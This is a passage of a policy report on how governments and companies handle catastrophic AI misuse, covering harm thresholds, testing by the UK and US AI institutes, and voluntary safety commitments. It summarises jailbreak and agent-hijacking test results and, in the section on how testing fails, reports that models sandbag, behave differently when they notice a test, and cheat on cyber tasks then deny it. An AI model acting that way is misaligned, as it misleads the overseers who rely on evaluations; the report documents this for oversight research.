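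Experts elsewhere use "catastrophic" for something far larger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 specialists, the top level of severity begins at 1 million deaths, 20,000 times California's figure of 50. The exact number hardly matters for a biological attack, because nobody can predict the toll of a release closely enough to tell 50 deaths from 100.

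The main difficulty with a harm threshold is that a government must act before the harm happens in order to prevent it. It therefore has to estimate the risk in advance, largely from tests of what the model can do. This means a harm threshold cannot replace a capability threshold, though it can help officials decide where to set one.

How demanding a figure is also depends on what it triggers. In California's SB 53, the figures determine which risks a company must assess and write about, which is a modest demand. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which the press obtained in October 2026, reuses those figures as the test for blocking a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that the danger to people would also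 have to be imminent. Officials would therefore have to show, before any attack, that dozens of people were in immediate danger, and the novice trials suggest that this would be hard.

### The British answer of January 2026

Britain had the best-known testing institute but no law on frontier models, so it was unclear what the government would do if a test found a dangerous capability. On 2 January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability, including for CBRN weapons, at which it would act (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

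Kanishka Narayan, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied on 14 January that the department does not set such thresholds in other departments' areas. The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence share responsibility for managing the risks of CBRN weapons, including defining "thresholds for harm". UK AISI, which is part of Narayan's department, studies what models can do and advises on safeguards.

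The question was about the whole government, but Narayan answered for one department and neither confirmed nor denied that a threshold existed. The other four departments may have a secret one, and secrecy could be justified if the details would show attackers which kinds of help matter most. But developers cannot plan around a secret threshold, and Parliament cannot check whether ministers have acted on it.

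AI companies promised in Seoul to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies reduced them. The thresholds they have published are vague, and the companies can rewrite them, but outsiders can at least read them and object. The thresholds commit only the companies and do not oblige a British minister to act when a model crosses one.

The gap was still there in November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in the British framework, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for the decision.

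### Proposals for a common hazard scale

Several proposals of 2026 would replace the companies' separate thresholds with public ones. The most ambitious is an American plan from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Federal standards, defence, intelligence and health agencies, together with the national laboratories, would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The scheme is modelled on the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and on the biosafety levels that set laboratory precautions for a given pathogen.

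The comparison with pathogens is only partly helpful because the level for anthrax does not change from month to month, while an AI model may become more dangerous when someone connects it to new software or removes its refusals. A level would therefore have to apply to a model together with its safeguards and the way its developer releases it.

Anterola and colleagues try to account for this by using expected harm as a common unit. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the totals with and without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the total rises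 to $300 million, so AI has added $200 million. They also include a factor for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for one restricted to approved customers, and possibly above 1 for open weights.

With such a unit, officials could compare OpenAI's cyber threshold with Google DeepMind's and set a minimum for both, and companies could still choose stricter limits. But the inputs to the calculation are uncertain. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to support any number for biological attacks.

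That finding makes six months look short for a hazard scale that includes biological weapons. The agencies could avoid numerical thresholds, as biosafety levels largely do, and rely on expert descriptions of what a model can help someone achieve. They would still need agreed tests to decide which description fits a particular model. Industry has not solved this problem for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) found that OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework was far more specific about overriding state laws than about threshold definitions and measurement methods, which the framework left largely to the government.

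## Testing models in government institutes

A threshold based on a model's abilities is useful only if someone measures those abilities. Developers test their models, but they also want to sell them, so several governments set up institutes to run their own tests. The two oldest are UK AISI and CAISI, which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both test models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before release. Neither can forbid a model's release or require a developer to hand it over, so they have to negotiate each pre-deployment test with the developer.

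### The two institutes and their new names

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and observers concluded that it would leave bias and free speech to others. If anything, the change made catastrophic misuse more central to its work. The institute also kept studying loss of control, and Kyle's letter to Parliament warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as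 well as from people misusing them.

The American institute changed more. In late May 2025 the Trump administration was planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). A few days later the administration instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". CAISI still had to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it also had to compare American models with those of "adversaries" and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's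 *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The British institute is larger than its American counterpart. It began with far more money, and in December 2025 the UK government (2025) described the institute's testing team as the biggest of any state-backed AI body.

### Agreeing access

In the spring of 2024 many companies had not yet shared their most advanced models with the institutes before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said they were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. The American institute signed its first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's chronology. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google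 DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. By February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for testing before release, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

These agreements are voluntary on both sides of the Atlantic, whereas EU law gives the AI Office powers to evaluate models. The American centre leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in October 2026. The centre works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods, and those agencies presumably run any test that draws on secret knowledge of weapons.

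Testers can examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission because they can download it. But they can download it only once it is public, which is too late for a bad result to change the release.

### What the testers receive

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described how it tests models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it published in December 2025 after testing more than 30 systems over two years. Developers give it access through an API, which lets the testers' software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The testers work with a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, which they sometimes receive before the public release and which sometimes has different safeguards from the public version.

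The difference in safeguards matters because testers need different versions of a model to measure its capabilities and its safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a question about a virus, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly, so they need a version that will answer. They need to test safeguards on the version that customers will use.

Even with early access, testers may miss some of what a model can do. UK AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), though someone who stole the weights could. It also gives models less computing time per question than they could use, and does not always build a custom scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

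Scaffolds make a large difference to test scores. UK AISI's researchers spent two weeks improving the one they used with a leading model, and its score on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The better scaffold also reached a 25% success rate while processing about 13% as much text as the ordinary one needed. Testers who have a model for only a few days before its launch cannot do this kind of work, while attackers can take as long as they like afterwards. A low score in a government test is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

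### Measuring help with biology and chemistry

UK AISI starts with written questions that it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. It has over 280 in biology and a similar number in chemistry, all open-ended, about topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts at the start of 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score.

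In longer tasks, models write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Graders mark it out of ten, and a mark below five means that it lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute had some of them tried in a real laboratory to check that the marks were valid. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44%. In mid-2025 models also began to beat experts at problems posed with a photograph, such as identifying colonies in a dish. This matters to the argument about tacit knowledge because a novice who cannot describe a problem may still be able to photograph it.

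Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to arrange them in the right order. Hong and colleagues found a similar problem in their laboratory trial, where models often gave novices wrong sequences.

UK AISI also ran uplift studies. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, for example, their odds would be 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The model group's odds would then be 4.7 × 0.25 = 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%.

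That is still a big effect, but it is on writing rather than laboratory work. On laboratory work, the institute reported only that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It published no success rate for a comparison group with these findings, and keen participants may have both asked the model more questions and worked harder. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which came out two months later, is better evidence of whether models help novices in the laboratory. It found no clear difference in how many novices finished.

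### Measuring cyber capability

Cyber tests are easier to make realistic because testers can build a target and let the model attack it. UK AISI sorts its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require one to three years of experience. Two years later, the best models completed half. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which requires ten years or more.

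A second measure is the length of the tasks models can complete, counted as the time a human expert would take. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. UK AISI estimated that this length doubled at least every eight months or so. At that rate, it multiplies by about 2.8 each year.

The hardest test is a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a real target. The model has to find hidden "flags", each marking one stage of an attack. One range has nine flags, and UK AISI published results for the first three. It found that models got the easiest one increasingly often but seldom got the other two, even though each flag was scored separately.

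Such findings go out of date within months. In April 2026 the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from the work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### Trying the safeguards

UK AISI's experts test safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that the AI company's rules forbid. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they tested, and the resulting answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

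Every system's safeguards can eventually be bypassed, so the institute measures how long that takes. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a method that was already public. The second system required a new method and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

Developers can fairly call this progress, as UK AISI did. The institute attributed the gain to extra layers of protection, such as live monitoring of conversations and faster repair of known flaws. But the comparison covers two systems, and only for biology, the category that companies defend best. Other recent systems could be bypassed with simple, widely available methods, and requests outside biology were often much easier to get through. Open-weight models were the hardest to protect. Seven hours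 is also the time it took to find a method, and an attacker who finds one can share it with others until the developer notices and blocks it.

More capable models do not automatically resist attacks better. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. If so, governments can more reasonably expect pressure on companies to have an effect than if safety were a by-product of capability or technically out of reach.

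Even imperfect safeguards give defenders time before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. UK AISI put the general gap between closed and open models at four to eight months. In a later study of cyber skills, it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. So the time safeguards can give defenders has been shrinking, at least for cyberattacks.

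### Who sees the results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared its findings mainly inside government and with the companies. Developers can use these findings to fix flaws before launch. In one case, the institute found serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, and the developer fixed them before releasing the model.

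The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the first broad account for the public. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents it as a way to cut through "hype and misinformation". The report describes one system that held out for seven hours and another that held out for ten minutes, but it names no models or companies, so a hospital or bank choosing between products cannot find out which was which. UK AISI replies that it wanted to show trends, not rank developers, and that it withholds details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. Preventing misuse is a sound reason to withhold the test questions, but it does not explain why the companies' names are secret. However, companies that lend their models voluntarily might stop if the institute embarrassed them.

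The Americans have been readier to name names when the models are Chinese.

### A worked example: CAISI and DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. President Trump had told it to study Chinese frontier models in his AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines instead of using the company's service, so the results don't reflect any filter that DeepSeek might add for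 its customers.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agent hijacking was also 12 times as likely to succeed against it. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will act against its user. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software.

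CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, and that DeepSeek downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

For catastrophic misuse, the evaluation is less alarming than Lutnick suggested when he said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A model that answers almost any malicious request is dangerous only to the extent that its answers help, and CAISI found DeepSeek's models well behind on the cyber skills an attacker would want. NIST highlighted no separate result for biology or chemistry. Much of the evaluation concerns dangers to DeepSeek's users, such as stolen passwords, rather than misuse by them.

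The comparison of refusals is also open to criticism. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a higher score would have given little protection against a determined user. The same applies to gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with public weights. The 8% figure measures resistance to a known jailbreak, but UK AISI's experts broke the safeguards of every system they tested, including American ones, once they had time to develop new jailbreaks.

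NIST claimed in a heading that DeepSeek models are more expensive than comparable American ones. Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. That finding is fair for the one model, but it only weakly supports a claim about the two countries' industries.

CAISI's measurements look more trustworthy than the press statements around them, although its orders to secure American dominance give it a reason to find that American models lead. Its later work is the best evidence of this. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4, CAISI first reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, then reported results on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks separately from the rest. It ran the longer tasks on Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, and published the budget it allowed for each. In 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2,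 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, and reported that no publicly available attack had succeeded in hijacking it. An agency that only wanted to disparage Chinese products would be unlikely to publish that finding.

### How testing fails

A developer can decline to take part in testing, even if it has given an institute access before. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, 2026). After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, he faced questions in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic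 expert warns of catastrophe*).

A bad result does not stop a release either. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." His appeal suggests that he had no power to refuse a release. In the United States, Lutnick had ruled out regulation and promised to strengthen the voluntary approach instead. Companies may well be more willing to bring a model to an adviser than to a regulator, but the advice helps only if they act on it.

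A model may also behave differently during a test than it normally would. It could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". UK AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, even open-weight models several generations old. To see whether they do it unprompted, the institute ran an automated check on more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no model reasoning about underperforming, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitors could not detect. It had also tried to find signs of deception in models' internal activity, which worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complex task.

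Models can also cheat to score higher than their skill warrants. In July 2026 UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did and that most would not admit it when asked. CAISI has published research on the same problem. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden route looks more skilled than it is, so testers may raise a false alarm, while a model that sandbags, or holds back, looks safe. Testers who see only the final score cannot tell either from an honest result, so they need the full record of what the model did. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AISI issued technical guidance on gaps in the testing of frontier models.

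Secrecy makes all of this harder for outsiders to judge, and Parliament has also had difficulty arranging a meeting with the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for one in July 2026. On 7 September it wrote to the institute's director that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

### The institutes in December 2026

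UK AISI has gained funding and moved closer to the prime minister. Burnham abolished its parent department in July 2026 and placed the institute in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She had said in May that how fast the technology moves compared with governments "keeps me up at night". In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That month UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government.

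The AI Security Institute still has no power to compel a test. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On 30 November, The Straits Times reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

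*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some still do not. Because of the order, the American institute, CAISI, changed its name again in October, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers remain voluntary, though it now has a part in the pre-release review that the president created in June.

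Control over the centre is shifting to the White House. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help run it. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move would bring the testers closer to the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model, but also to people with a political interest in the results.

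## Relying on companies' voluntary commitments

The testing institutes cannot block a release, so how a dangerous model is handled has depended mostly on what its developer promised to do. Companies made promises to the White House in 2023, to the British and South Korean governments in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None of these agreements has a penalty for a company that breaks it.

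### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

Three of the commitments bear directly on catastrophic misuse. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to look for dangerous abilities, including those relevant to CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to share what they learned about dangerous abilities with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by employees. The other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, marks on AI-generated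 sound and images, public reports on each model, and research into social risks and benefits.

The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it would not have covered the models of a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and they remained in place after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

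### The Seoul text, clause by clause

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 are more specific about dangerous models. Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. In February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added the names of companies that had joined since, bringing the total to 20.

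Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), set out what the companies would do:

- I. Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider foreseeable misuse, how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, the results of outside tests.
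- II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain the choice, give examples, and monitor how close each model comes. Home governments should contribute as appropriate.
- III. Explain how the company will keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights.
- IV. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. It will continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold and, "in the extreme", will not develop or deploy the model at all.
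- V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and take account of new standards and best practice.
- VI. Keep to the first five paragraphs, and assign people and resources to the work.
- VII. Tell the public how the work is going, unless this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Share more detail with trusted parties such as the home government, as appropriate.
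- VIII. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Paragraph IV is the only one that could stop a release, and the company makes every judgement involved in applying it. The company chooses the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by stating that no outsiders take part. The only government that paragraph VII names as a recipient of a company's confidential details is that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For an American developer, that is the US government, although Britain and South Korea had obtained the promise.

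The text also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

### From a test to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that require certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic developed the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, with METR and published it in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later worked at Anthropic, called such rules "if-then commitments". He argued that people who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if it appears.

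Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 shows how such commitments work. The company had already set a threshold for help with CBRN weapons and the accompanying safeguards, known as ASL-3. When tests left doubt about whether the model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic's policy required those safeguards. If the company had been unable to put them in place, it would have had to pause. It had also committed to notify the US government of any model that needed security above the previous tier.

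SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends a stricter version of the rule, with one measurable test for the danger and another for the strength of the safeguards. For example, a company might decide that if novices with its model write workable plans twice as often as novices without it, then hired experts must need at least 40 hours to get past its filters. (Both numbers are invented.) UK AISI compared two systems in 2025, and an expert broke the more resistant one in about seven hours, so it would fail the 40-hour requirement. The company would then have to improve the filters or hold the model back, and an outsider who saw both test results could tell whether it had kept its rule.

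Published frameworks seldom allow such a check. SaferAI's researchers scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many avoided committing to important steps, such as pausing, by using phrases like "may consider". Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. If all of them did this, each could relax its standards because the others had.

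The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have made much firmer promises without waiting for new science.

### How well companies kept their promises

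By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not given the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The most systematic check came in August 2025, when Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

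The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored worst on some of the promises that matter most for catastrophic misuse. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute, and only those two showed that their red-teaming covered all the promised risks. Companies did far better on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of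 them got full marks partly because they made no models that generate sound or images.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, though it may still have done so. A company has good reason not to publish details of how it guards its weights, and some signatories, such as Salesforce, mainly build products on models and have less to guard. The study also cannot show whether a high scorer acted because of its promise, since it might have run the same tests anyway, and the White House had created no way to find out. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as compliance, fit each company's business, and require a public progress report, for example after six months.

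The Seoul promise is easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them during that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Zhang, Kodama and colleagues found that eight of the 20 signatories still lacked one, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai).

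Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate domestic commitments in December 2024 to assess safety before release and keep testing afterwards. An update in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Compliance is hard to verify in China too. A survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

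Companies that had published frameworks sometimes released new models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

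The Seoul text allowed all three decisions. It calls for public reporting but sets no deadline, and it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The delay matters because people can misuse a model from the day it comes out, while outside experts have nothing to examine until the report appears.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained a strong form of the promise in paragraph IV. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer included that commitment.

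Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden, but the public is little safer if a less careful rival soon releases an equally capable model. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore opens with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. It also provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules on publication and external review. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

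The policy director of METR, which had helped develop the original, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for potential catastrophic risks from AI. Another concern was that losing clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows a little with each model but never reaches a point that forces a decision.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound, though limited. A promise that a company does not expect to keep is worse than none, because governments may rely on it. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop central commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. SaferAI's researchers had found that the industry largely lacked independent oversight, a gap that external review could fill.

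But the pause was the part of the policy meant for the worst case. A pause that depends on what competitors do gives the least protection in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues conclude that governments should write such requirements into law.

Anthropic has often revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The July 2026 edition was the ninth in under three years and the fifth since February. Frequent revision can be useful in a fast-moving field, but a government relying on the policy has to keep rereading it. An earlier change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), outside observers thought that the change weakened several commitments, but no outside body could object or demand a justification.

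### The case for and against voluntary promises

The clearest advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, three months before President Biden signed his executive order and more than two years before California's governor signed SB 53. The Seoul commitments covered companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia at once, which no legislature could have done.

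Voluntary rules can also change as quickly as the models do. A law that fixed a list of biology tests in 2023 might now require tests that every model passes. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and focus on aims other than reducing their legal risk.

Voluntary commitments can also serve as a trial run for law. As Karnofsky had hoped, the EU, California and New York built on the companies' frameworks when they wrote binding rules. Legislators could require what several developers were already doing, which made it harder for others to argue that it was impossible.

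The promises also appear to have changed what some companies did. In 2025, Anthropic added costly protections that no law required, because its own policy was to act when in doubt. Rost, who is otherwise critical, acknowledges that the leading developers have invested more in safety than any law required.

Critics of voluntary commitments argue that companies write the terms, judge their own compliance and amend the terms when they like. Rost rated six systems for governing AI on six tests from political theory. Voluntary commitments failed four tests, the worst result of any system, while the EU AI Act failed none. One test was accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what a company did, and that some body can make the company justify itself and impose consequences. Rost found none of these conditions working under voluntary commitments. For example, when OpenAI in 2024 dissolved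 the team responsible for controlling much more powerful future systems, nobody outside the company had the authority to ask what would replace it.

These ratings come from one person, Rost, who also devised the framework, and another analyst might be more lenient. Rost also counts the lack of a democratic mandate as a failure, but almost no corporate policy has one. The criticism of accountability is much harder to answer because it matches what happened with the missing frameworks, the late reports and the promise to pause.

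Laws would not necessarily have done better. Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence yet on how voluntary and mandatory approaches compare, because both are so new. A badly drafted law can be as vague as a promise. But a law can add a penalty for breaking it, which matters most when a company has a finished model, a worrying test result and a competitor about to launch, because promises are easy to keep until then.

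### The White House accord of September 2026

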